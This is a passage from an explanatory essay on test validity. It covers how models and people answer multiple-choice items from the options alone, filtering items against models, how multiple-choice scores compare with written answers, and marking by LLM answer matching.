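| Question and options | 57.3 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
| Passage and options | 68.2 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Everything | 85.0 | 84.5 | 69.8 |

The second row is the closest to the SAT experiments, except that the systems saw one question at a time and couldn't combine clues across questions. On ReClor, the systems achieved most of their no-passage score from the options alone. When they had the passage, seeing the question raised their score by barely a point.

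Testing a system on a set it wasn't trained on shows where such success comes from. The system that learned from ReClor's options alone scored 49.0 percent on ReClor, but 26.1 percent on RACE++ and 18.3 percent on COSMOSQA. It had apparently learned the habits of ReClor's item writers, like a test-wise student who knows that a certain teacher makes the correct answer longest. A system trained on the questions and options of RACE++ scored 57.3 percent on RACE++ and almost as high, 54.0 percent, on COSMOSQA. General knowledge, such as what people usually do when it rains, would carry over in this way.

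A small gap between scores with and without the passage can mean that the items give too much away or that the reader is weak. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) tested a system on items from Cambridge English examinations. On the intermediate B1 items, it scored 90.4 percent with the passage and 50.4 percent without. On the advanced C1 items, it scored 56.9 and 51.4 percent. Because accuracy without the passage was similar at all levels, the researchers concluded that the advanced examinations are harder because the passages are harder to understand. That is plausible, and a better reader would have gained more from the C1 passages, so the 5.5-point gap is weak evidence about whether people need them.

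### Options without the question

Language models can often do better than chance even without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat the score it would have got by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The researchers found no evidence that the models had memorised the items, and the models' preferences for particular options did not fully explain the result. They suspected that the models sometimes inferred the missing question, which would be abduction, or reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation.

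In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could learn to identify the correct answer from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without showing it the questions, then tested it on items it had not seen. If a benchmark had no separate training items, they trained on a random half of the test and tested on the other half.

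The last column applies the usual correction for guessing to their results.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro asks questions about images, and the classifier reached 51 percent on it without seeing the image or the question. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce faults of this kind. SuperGPQA did comparatively well in BenchMarker's review of writing flaws, but the classifier did much better than chance on it, so an item can apparently follow the writing rules and still contain clues to the answer.

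The options added in MMLU-Pro made guessing harder but gave the classifier more clues, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added distractors. If the classifier learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style, it could discard most of these distractors and choose among the original options. It got 39 percent of such choices right on MMLU, which would account for nearly all of its 41 percent on MMLU-Pro. The classifier also did well on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model had written the questions and all the options, scoring 61 percent.

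The experiment by Chandak and colleagues shows that a model can score high on these benchmarks without the ability they are named for, so the score alone can't establish that a model has it. The 87 percent for HellaSwag doesn't show that other models with high scores ignored the beginnings of the passages. Chandak and colleagues noted that a model need not use such shortcuts when it can see the question, and their classifier was trained on thousands of items for this one purpose. Without that training, the same Qwen model scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone, compared with 41 percent after it. A better classifier might score even higher from the options alone.

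People who take exams rarely get this kind of practice, though coaching for a particular test comes close. A model may have had such practice without anyone intending it, if its training included many items in the style of a benchmark.

### When inferring the question is a shortcut

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the questions. The models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 had the highest options-only accuracy, 55.7 percent on ARC.

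The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC options by the strategies in them. Models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. They also used superficial cues, as when one model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent.

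Neither the SAT students' questionnaires nor the models' written reasoning proves how they reached their answers. The models' reasoning did pass some checks, such as mentioning clues that the researchers had planted in the options. A model could also "guess" a question easily if the item had been in its training data. The researchers could not rule this out, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word.

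A model can answer one ARC item correctly by picking the odd one out. The item asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, which is correct, because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. The new options tested the same chemistry without the kitchen clue, so the model's original success did not depend on chemistry.

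*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from an examination for Ukrainian judges. The hidden question is what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are to "perform minor everyday transactions" and to "perform various everyday transactions". "Minor" is the word in the Civil Code, and "various" isn't the language of the law, so someone who rejects the second option without seeing the question is using knowledge of the code. This is a legitimate way to earn part of the point if the score is supposed to show that a candidate knows the law, but not if it is supposed to show that the candidate can apply the law to a given question.

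Suppose the options in a science test are to repeat a measurement several times, to change several conditions at once, to stop as soon as the result looks right, and to leave out results that don't fit. The question is almost certainly about making an experiment reliable. A pupil who infers this without seeing the question and chooses the first option must know something about experiments, so the correct choice is good evidence of the knowledge the item is meant to test. The item may still be poor, because the other three options are bad advice in almost any experiment.

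Inferring the question also can't raise anybody's score in the normal test, because the question is already on the page. Options-only accuracy that comes from this strategy therefore overstates the problem. The kitchen clue and the odd wording of a false legal statement, however, still work when the question is visible. Balepur and colleagues were right to argue that options-only success is not always a flaw, but somebody has to look at the items to tell when it is.

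On the SAT, reconstructing a passage's theme without reading it is harder to classify. It is a shortcut if the score is supposed to show that a student understood the passage. But colleges use the verbal score mainly to predict how students will do, and inferring a theme from fragments may well help them there. Katz and colleagues judged the test by whether it measured what it was named for, while Freedle and Kostin were willing to count the underlying skill as part of reading. More data on scores without the passage would not have settled that part of their disagreement.

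Three of the models in the 2025 study did about as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it when they answered directly. They may have relied on clues in the options even when they could see the question, or they may have found the graduate-level questions too hard to make much use of, like the system that gained so little from the C1 passages. When these models reasoned before answering, seeing the question helped them noticeably more, so the questions did contain information they could use.

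### Filtering items against a model

If a model can answer an item without the question, developers can drop the item or change its distractors. They have done this since at least *SWAG* (2018), a benchmark in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a described scene. Its developers had noticed that people who write wrong endings leave patterns in length and word choice, so they generated many wrong endings by machine and selected among them with a procedure called adversarial filtering. They split the items at random and trained a model on one part to tell real endings from wrong ones. In the other part, they replaced wrong endings that the model easily spotted with ones that it rated as more plausible. They repeated this with a new split each time until it made no further difference.

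*HellaSwag* (2019) applied the procedure with stronger models, and people then removed false endings that seemed realistic. Chandak and colleagues' classifier still reached 87 percent on it from the options alone. The models used to select the false endings had misclassified them, but the endings contained patterns that a later model could learn. GoldenSwag was meant to have fewer such faults. Models did score lower on it when they were only prompted with the options, but training a classifier revealed patterns that prompting had missed.

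Ovcharov tested whether filtering out items that one model can answer without the question also protects against another model. The test used a bank of 11,990 four-option items published by Ukraine's judicial qualification commission. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each item, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3 percent of the time. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 items, while random guessing would average about 0.2 such items. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, along with nine that had too few usable answers, leaving 8,128 items, about two-thirds of the bank.

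Some models choose certain answer positions more often than others, so their scores on the remaining items need a correction. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92 percent of these items, and A was correct on 29 percent. Its position preferences alone would give an expected accuracy of 28.7 percent, almost exactly its actual score. The table compares several models' options-only accuracy with the accuracy expected from their position preferences alone.

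| Model | Options-only accuracy on the filtered items | Expected from position habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

GPT-5.6 answered half of the filtered bank correctly without seeing the questions, even though Haiku's own results suggested that the filter had worked. The other models that Ovcharov tested scored within about three points of what their answering habits alone would produce. The filter therefore failed mainly against the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

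Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this, although the bank had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor in each of several hundred items and asked models to supply its wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a near-exact match in 8.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 percent, so they may have seen some of the items. But without the question, they answered those items no better than the rest. Copying from statutes doesn't explain it either. A program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for each option's wording would have got only 12.8 percent of the items right. Ovcharov concluded that the models recognise which option is plausible as law. Nobody has tested Ukrainian lawyers on the options alone, so it isn't known whether people could do the same.

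Filtering also pushes Haiku's score below chance, to 20.4 percent, because the filter keeps items on which Haiku prefers a wrong option. Models with similar preferences may be at a disadvantage too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warned that the ranking of models can depend on which model did the filtering.

Filtering also changes what a test covers. Ovcharov's filter kept 74 percent of the items on administrative law but only 61 percent of those on general legal knowledge. With the questions visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.0 percent on a sample of the items that the filter kept and 90.5 percent on a sample of those it removed. Clues in the removed items may have helped Sonnet, or those items may have covered law on which models are more accurate even without clues. In the second case, the filter removed valid evidence of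 knowledge along with the clues.

Ovcharov replaced the distractors with the correct answers to other items, so that every option was real law. On 197 items, Sonnet's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected by chance with four options. Ovcharov considered the new items just as exploitable as the old, because a test taker could reverse the pattern. But avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would earn only (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7 percent, barely above chance. The rewriting therefore did more good than Ovcharov concluded, although a trained classifier might score higher.

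Developers still filter widely, especially in benchmarks that ask about images. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied two filters to 43 image benchmarks, removing items that every model answered correctly and items that models could mostly answer without the image. The filters together removed 30 percent of 386,324 items. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also screens out questions that people or models could answer without looking, but does not name the models it used to discard items that were too easy. Readers therefore can't tell whether the screening favoured some of the models the benchmark later ranks.

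Using many models makes the result depend less on any one of them. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask for help when an image shows too little, used 22 models from 10 families. It treated an item as giving away its answer if at least six of the 22 got it right at the first attempt. This threshold is so strict that it could discard nearly half of a sound set, because if all 22 models were guessing independently among the four answers, six or more would be right on 48 percent of items.

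Further training can also undo a filter. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed questions about videos that a model could answer from the text alone in all three attempts, which lowered its text-only accuracy to 19.3 percent. Because this removed only the shortcuts the model could already use, the researchers measured how much text-only accuracy on the remaining questions rose after further training, and counted any rise as a shortcut learned in that training.

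Some items don't need filtering because their options mean nothing without the question. In LEXam, a set of Swiss university law questions, such items list numbered statements in the question and offer options such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8 percent on 1,655 of these items without the question, and 80.8 and 64.2 percent with it. But these options resemble the combined options that, according to Downing, studies of human examinees generally found harmful. They also give another kind of clue, since a student who knows that statement i is false can rule out every option that includes it.

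For reading and listening tests, a better design is to use the same question with different passages. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) describes a listening test with balanced speeches on each topic, so that knowing the topic doesn't reveal which side a speaker takes. A reading test could likewise include one passage in which orchard owners welcome bats and another in which they want to get rid of them, and ask after each one what the owners think of bats. Someone who hasn't read the passages has no reason to give different answers, and the same answer can't be right for both. This only works when the answer depends on the passage, which it wouldn't for a question about the boiling point of water.

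## Choosing an answer compared with producing one

The simplest way to stop answer options from giving clues is to remove the options. The test taker then has to produce an answer, called a constructed response, instead of selecting one. Constructed responses take longer to write and mark, so testers want to know whether they measure anything that selected answers don't. Researchers have studied this mainly by checking whether the two kinds of test rank people in the same order.

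### Correcting a correlation for chance

Suppose a class takes a multiple-choice history test and a written one, and the scores correlate at 0.72. The tests may measure partly different abilities. But random errors, such as lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test and inconsistent marking of the written one, would keep the correlation below 1 even if both tests measured exactly the same knowledge.

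The usual correction divides the observed correlation, r, by the highest value that chance errors would normally allow, given the reliabilities of the two tests, r₁ and r₂:

corrected correlation = r / √(r₁r₂).

If the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90 and the written test 0.70, the divisor is √(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.79, and the corrected correlation is about 0.91. Squaring this shows that the two tests share 82 percent of the reliable differences between pupils. The remaining 18 percent comes from something that only one of the tests measures.

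The correction for unreliability removes only the effect of random error. In the invented history and biology results that illustrated Campbell and Fiske's method, the two history tests correlated 0.50 and had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80. The correction raises the correlation only to 0.61, because skill with a format is as stable as knowledge of history, so its effect remains.

A small error in the reliabilities can change the conclusion. If the written test's reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.98, and the tests would look almost interchangeable. The formula also assumes that random errors on the two tests are unrelated. If some pupils take both tests on a day when they are ill, both their scores will fall, and the correlation will be too high.

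A corrected correlation of 1 would show only that the two tests rank pupils in the same order once random error is removed. Suppose four pupils score 18, 15, 12 and 9 with options and 14, 11, 8 and 5 without them. The correlation is 1, but every pupil scores four points lower without options, and with a pass mark of 10, two pupils pass instead of three.

The pupils may also use different methods on the two tests. When they are given options, as on Kane's algebra test, they can substitute each one into the equation instead of solving it. Scores on the two tests could still correlate perfectly if the pupils who are best at arithmetic are also best at algebra. The correlation might then fall if some teachers drilled their pupils in trying out the options.

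### Comparisons with students

Traub and Fisher tested 199 eighth-graders on the same content in three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice and Coombs's elimination format. They put two sets of mathematical items and two sets of verbal items into each format, making 12 tests. In mathematics, they found no evidence that any of the formats measured a different ability. In verbal comprehension, the written tests measured something different from both kinds of multiple choice.

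It was unclear what that something was. Traub and Fisher used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between tests. They needed five factors, of which the main two were mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Only one of the three minor factors looked even slightly like skill with a format. They had also tested the pupils' memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions, but these measures didn't explain the minor factors as expected.

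Later studies mostly found that a single ability was enough to explain scores on both formats. One of these studies, by Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), analysed the Advanced Placement (AP) examination in computer science, which American high school students can take for college credit. According to Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, a single-factor model tended to fit such data better than a model with a separate factor for each format. Where two factors did fit better, they correlated between 0.74 and 0.94 in one study and at least 0.94 in another. Two factors share 88 percent of their variance at a correlation of 0.94, but only 55 percent at 0.74.

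In a 2003 synthesis of earlier studies, Michael Rodriguez found that the average correlation between scores on written-response and multiple-choice items was close to 1 when the items had the same stem, and lower when they did not. Items with the same stem differ only in whether they give options. Items with different stems may also differ in what they ask about, so the lower correlation isn't necessarily an effect of the format.

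*On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Thissen, Wainer and Lukhele, 1994) compared how much information different types of test item give per minute of testing. According to Schult and Sparfeldt, the study used results from 18,462 students who took the AP chemistry examination. Multiple-choice items gave 8 to 19 times as much information per minute as constructed-response items, depending on the student's ability. For a student of average ability, an essay would need about 20 times as long as multiple-choice items to give the same information.

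On AP examinations, the multiple-choice part correlated more highly with the written part than the written part did with itself, according to the review in Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*. The correction formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the multiple-choice part has a reliability of 0.90, the written part has a reliability of 0.50, and the two would correlate 0.95 without chance errors. The observed correlation is then 0.95 × √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.64, while two equivalent written tests would correlate 0.50. A teacher could therefore predict students' scores on their next essay paper better from their multiple-choice scores than from their last essay paper.

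That advantage depends on the two parts measuring nearly the same thing. If their correlation without chance errors were only 0.70, the observed correlation would fall to 0.47, and the last essay paper would be the better guide. Adding more multiple-choice items cannot make up for an ability that only the essays measure. The advantage in time was also much smaller in a computer-based science test for schoolchildren, where multiple choice gave at most twice as much information per minute.

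Schult and Sparfeldt compared multiple-choice and written items in two international tests of fourth-graders, PIRLS 2006 in reading and TIMSS 2007 in mathematics. Both tests contain roughly equal numbers of each. They built separate scales for the two formats and compared their reliability using data from 119,413 children in reading and 160,922 in mathematics. They then used smaller German samples to see how well each scale matched school grades.

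Multiple-choice questions measured average readers more precisely, while written answers were more precise for very weak and very strong readers. The pattern was similar in mathematics. All the scales correlated about 0.5 with grades. The correlations for the two formats differed by 0.01 in reading, and the multiple-choice correlation was 0.02 higher in mathematics. Schult and Sparfeldt concluded that testers could choose between the formats on other grounds, such as cost.

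This is good evidence that neither format is better at predicting grades, but weaker evidence that they measure the same thing. Two tests that each correlate 0.5 with grades could correlate anywhere from −0.5 to 1 with each other. PIRLS also mostly used the two formats to test different skills. Children had to write their answers to 28 of the 34 items about interpreting and combining ideas, but most items about finding stated facts or drawing simple inferences were multiple choice. Developers of such tests also often discard items that don't fit with the rest in trials, which could remove the items on which the format matters.

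### Why verbal questions differ from mathematical ones

The contrast Traub and Fisher found between mathematics and verbal comprehension probably comes from what pupils have to write. A pupil who has solved 3x + 5 = 20 writes "5", which takes hardly more skill than marking the option. Asked what "reluctant" means, the same pupil might easily pick "unwilling" from a list but write "when you feel bad about something". She has to put a half-formed idea into words, and a marker has to decide whether the words are good enough. A written verbal test may therefore also measure how well pupils express themselves, and it gives no credit for knowing enough to rule out the other options.

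If this is right, the difference should shrink when markers follow clear rules and ignore style. The PIRLS results are consistent with that, since trained markers agreed on 93 percent of the written answers and the format made little difference. Hollingworth and colleagues also cite a 1990 study of third-graders' reading that found the two formats similar. The verbal difference in the 1977 study therefore does not hold for all reading tests.

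Hollingworth and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which eighth-graders took a test of fraction arithmetic in multiple-choice and written formats. Both formats measured the same construct, but the written answers revealed more about the pupils' misconceptions. On 1/2 + 1/3, for example, a pupil can write 1/5, a mistake that the item writer may not have thought to include among the options.

### Written questions that are more than missing options

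Many of these studies compared multiple-choice items with the same items with the options removed. A written question that asks only for a word or number that could have been one of the options unsurprisingly measures much the same thing as the multiple-choice version. Defenders of written tests usually mean questions that ask students to explain, compare or show how they got an answer. Rodriguez wrote in 2002 that the two formats measure the same thinking "if we write them to do so".

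Hollingworth and colleagues avoided written items that could just as easily have been multiple choice. They tested pupils in grades 3 to 8 in Ohio and analysed the results of 3,918 of them. In one item, third-graders read a story and a factual text about squirrels, then compared the two texts in a Venn diagram. In mathematics, pupils had to show their work as well as give an answer. Markers awarded up to four points for each written item.

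A statistical check found no significant sign of a second ability in any of the six grades, in either subject. But the researchers acknowledged that with only about 20 items per test, the check was poor at detecting two abilities that correlate 0.7. Some reliabilities were also very low. In third-grade mathematics, they were 0.55 for multiple choice and 0.36 for written answers, so even if both formats measured the same skill, the expected correlation between scores would be only √(0.55 × 0.36) = 0.44. The study addressed a better question than most, but it could easily have missed a real difference.

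Marking was a practical obstacle to better studies and better tests. Hollingworth and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that testing science with practical, open-ended tasks would cost about $102 per student to reach a score reliability of 0.80. Students also leave open-ended items blank more often than multiple-choice items.

### Language models without the options

Students tend to find multiple-choice items easier than the same items without options, even when both formats rank the students similarly. This difference in difficulty matters more with language models, because people often take a model's percentage score as a measure of what it can do.

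Both people and models score lower when the answer options are removed. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) paired medical multiple-choice items with free-response versions. Without the options, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39 percentage points lower on average, and people scored 22 points lower. The models may have relied more on the options than people did, but the size of the drop also depends on the starting score, because a group that starts at 90 percent can lose more points than one that starts at 60.

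Newer models still lose a lot of accuracy when the options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, with and without the options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the free-response answers with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 percent with the options to 50.9 percent without them, and every model lost at least about 24 points.

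The researchers concluded that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options instead of medical knowledge. Three other things could have contributed to the drop:

- **Guessing.** Correcting 82.3 percent for blind guessing among four options gives 76.4 percent, so this accounts for only about 6 of the 31 points.
- **Marking errors.** A veterinarian checked 25 of the answers that Claude had marked wrong and agreed each time. So small a sample can't rule out that one in nine of these verdicts was mistaken, but that would explain only 5 or 6 points.
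- **Unsuitable questions.** Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in the sets they used. One question asks only for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. An expert dentist could write a dozen true statements and still miss the one in the key.

Nobody has worked out how many of the 2,576 questions have this third problem, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from missing knowledge. But the problem affects every model, so it is less likely to explain why some lost more than others. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew for all six developers. Multiple choice had apparently understated how far the small models trailed the large ones at producing answers.

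The ranking changed as well. MedGemma 4B and 27B, which Google had specialised for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggested that models trained on medical data rely more on the options. But on MedBullets, the newest of the three benchmarks, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, close to the average, so the pattern doesn't hold for all medical questions.

### How answer matching works

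An evaluator who removes the options needs another way to mark the answers. A program that looks for the exact wording of the key would reject "CO₂" when the key is "carbon dioxide". People can recognise such equivalents, but they are slow. Chandak and colleagues spent about a minute on each answer when they marked MMLU-Pro by hand. At that rate, marking 12,000 answers from each of 17 models would take 3,400 hours.

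Answer matching leaves the comparison to a second language model. For a simple science item, it works like this:

1. The evaluator shows the model the question "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" without its four options.
2. The model writes an answer. It can reason at length first, but has to mark off its final answer, which in this case is "They absorb CO₂."
3. The second model, the matcher, gets the question, the key ("carbon dioxide") and the final answer. It decides whether the answer means the same as the key in the context of the question.
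4. The matcher gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average over all questions is the model's accuracy.

Chandak and colleagues instructed the matcher to accept an answer only if it contains at least as much information as the key. The answer "Labrador" therefore matches the key "dog", but not the other way round. A numerical answer must be within 1 percent of the key.

They also instructed the matcher not to judge whether the answer was true. Its task is easier than judging answers without a key, because it only has to recognize that "CO₂" and "carbon dioxide" are the same thing. A model without a key has to determine which gas plants use, and if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it will accept the wrong answer.

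*Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) had already ranked models on questions from nine sets without giving them options. But Chandak and colleagues argued that models had only recently become good enough at matching for evaluators to rely on it.

### Agreement with other ways of marking

Chandak and colleagues first compared scoring methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check which answers are correct. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the hardest problems in the set. The researchers then measured how often each method gave the same result as the program on individual problems.

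They expressed the agreement as Scott's π, which allows for chance. If Pₒ is the share of problems on which two methods agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

If both methods pass half of the answers, Pₑ is 0.5. A π of 0.97 then means they agree on 98.5 percent of the problems, and a π of 0.26 means they agree on 63 percent.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the program (π) |
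|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek v3 without the key | 0.72 |
| Asking the model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of the option texts | 0.07 |

Having the answer key mattered far more than the size of the marking model. Qwen3 1.7B (about 1.7 billion parameters) with the key did much better than DeepSeek v3 (671 billion) without it. When multiple choice disagreed with the program, 85 percent of the errors came from the model being tested choosing the right option but being unable to produce the right answer.

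In the fourth method, the model had to call the key true and every distractor false. Its overall accuracy was about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but the two methods often counted different problems as correct. A method can therefore give nearly the right overall accuracy without reliably showing which problems a model can solve.

The comparison disadvantages multiple choice more than it may seem, because the matcher and the program marked the same written answer, while the multiple-choice result came from a second attempt at the problem with the options in view. The low figure means that success with options is a poor guide to success without them on the same problem, not that anyone marked the multiple-choice answers wrongly.

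The 0.26 also doesn't contradict the high correlations among students, which were between total scores on many items and were often corrected for unreliability. The 0.26 is based on single answers, which are very unreliable measures, and it wasn't corrected for that. The chance errors in single answers largely cancel out in a total, so two formats can disagree on many items and still produce similar rankings.

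For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues compared the matchers with people. They marked 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and 792 answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with two researchers marking each set independently. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had one correct answer. Recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the key agreed less with the human markers, and multiple choice agreed less still. In more than 80 percent of their errors, the strongest judges accepted an answer that people had rejected.

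The human markers also worked from the key, because they were not experts in all the subjects. Their agreement with the matchers is good evidence that models can recognise an equivalent answer, but not that the keys were correct, since a person and a matcher with the same wrong key would make the same mistake.

Answer matching also changed the models' rankings. Among the 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1 Distill Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The researchers thought the models that rose had probably been tuned for conversation, in which users don't supply a list of answers.

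### Costs and errors

Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it uses a second model. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and models write longer ones when they see options. They tend to solve the problem first, and if their result isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one.

One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy, a measure of disorder, when nitrogen gas expands in a particular way. The correct answer is 0, because "total" includes the surroundings, whose entropy changes by an equal and opposite amount. Without options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is right for the gas alone. With options, it calculated the same number, didn't find it among the ten options, and picked the nearest, 3.2. Someone who understood entropy better might have reread the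 question on seeing that 2.89 was missing.

Matching rules can also cause errors. The 1 percent rule fails when the key is 0, as in this item, because every other number, however small, has a relative error of 200 percent. A model that rounded during its calculation and ended up with 0.001 would get no credit.

Allowing extra information is riskier, because a lenient matcher might accept an answer such as "carbon dioxide, or possibly oxygen". Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could gain marks by giving vague or multiple answers, though they warned that developers will optimise for any scoring method that matters. They suggested also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that does well only with the matcher looks suspicious.

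*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites research showing that model judges can also be biased, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers, and rankings hardly changed with a different matcher. A clear answer key probably leaves less room for bias, but their tests didn't include models that were trying to fool the matcher.

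A strict rule avoids some of these errors but creates others. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, used three models from different companies to mark short answers about English and Kiswahili, and took the majority verdict. The markers could ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing, but had to reject synonyms that weren't on a list of accepted answers. All three agreed on 97 percent of the answers about Kiswahili and 92 percent of those about English. During development, though, the researchers noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list. Somebody still has to read the rejected answers, because markers using the same incomplete list can all agree and be wrong.

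### Questions that need their options

Answer matching works only if the question is specific enough to determine the answer without the options. "Which of the following is correct?" is obviously too vague. "Which of these numbers is prime?", with 7 as the key, is also too vague, though less obviously. Without the options, 11 is just as good an answer, but a matcher that follows its instructions will reject it. A judge without a key would do better here, and a short program that tests whether the number is prime would do better still. Translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs also have too many good versions for a single key.

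Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options. DeepSeek v3 rated how well each of the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work without options, and about 5,500 passed. People then examined 800 of those and found 493 suitable. These results suggest that only about 28 percent of the benchmark's questions would work without options as written, though the true figure may differ somewhat because the researchers had balanced the 800 questions across subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions were suitable.

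The questions that still work without options aren't a representative sample of the original test. On MMLU-Pro, the share of questions from law, psychology and history fell considerably, because questions in science and engineering more often have a single answer, such as a number. Removing the options reduces construct-irrelevant easiness but can add to construct underrepresentation, Messick's other threat to validity. A model's score on the converted test is weaker evidence of its knowledge of law than its score on the original.

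Evaluators can rewrite some of the lost questions or list several accepted answers. "Which of these numbers is prime?" could become "What is the smallest prime number greater than 5?", which has only one answer. Other questions no longer test the intended skill when rewritten, particularly if that skill is telling similar things apart. Lelièvre and colleagues therefore used both formats. They used multiple choice to test contrasts and judgements, such as how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha" (one). They asked for short answers to test whether a model could supply a form or a term, such as the Kiswahili word for the negated form of a verb.

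Another approach keeps the options but makes them less helpful. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), several questions share one pool of options, and the model has to find the answer to each. Marking the answers doesn't require a second model. In a comparison of 11 models, the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst grew from 25 to 46 percentage points. The models lost accuracy only when the pool contained plausible wrong options, so this format still depends on good distractors. It also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, not whether it could have produced it.

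## What selected answers leave out

Removing the options from an item leaves its question as ready-made as before. Somebody has already picked out the problem, collected the relevant facts and left out the rest. This invented item resembles many in medical examinations:

A 20-year-old man has a severe headache that reached full strength within a minute. His neck is stiff, and light hurts his eyes. What is the most likely cause?

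The answer is bleeding around the brain. But a doctor who meets this man may hear only that he has an awful headache. She has to think to ask how suddenly it started, examine his neck, persuade him to go to hospital, and change her mind if a scan shows something else. The item tests none of these skills. That may not matter if the score is meant to show medical knowledge, but if it is meant to show skill at diagnosis, the test suffers from construct underrepresentation, even if its options contain no clues.

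### Questions with many good answers

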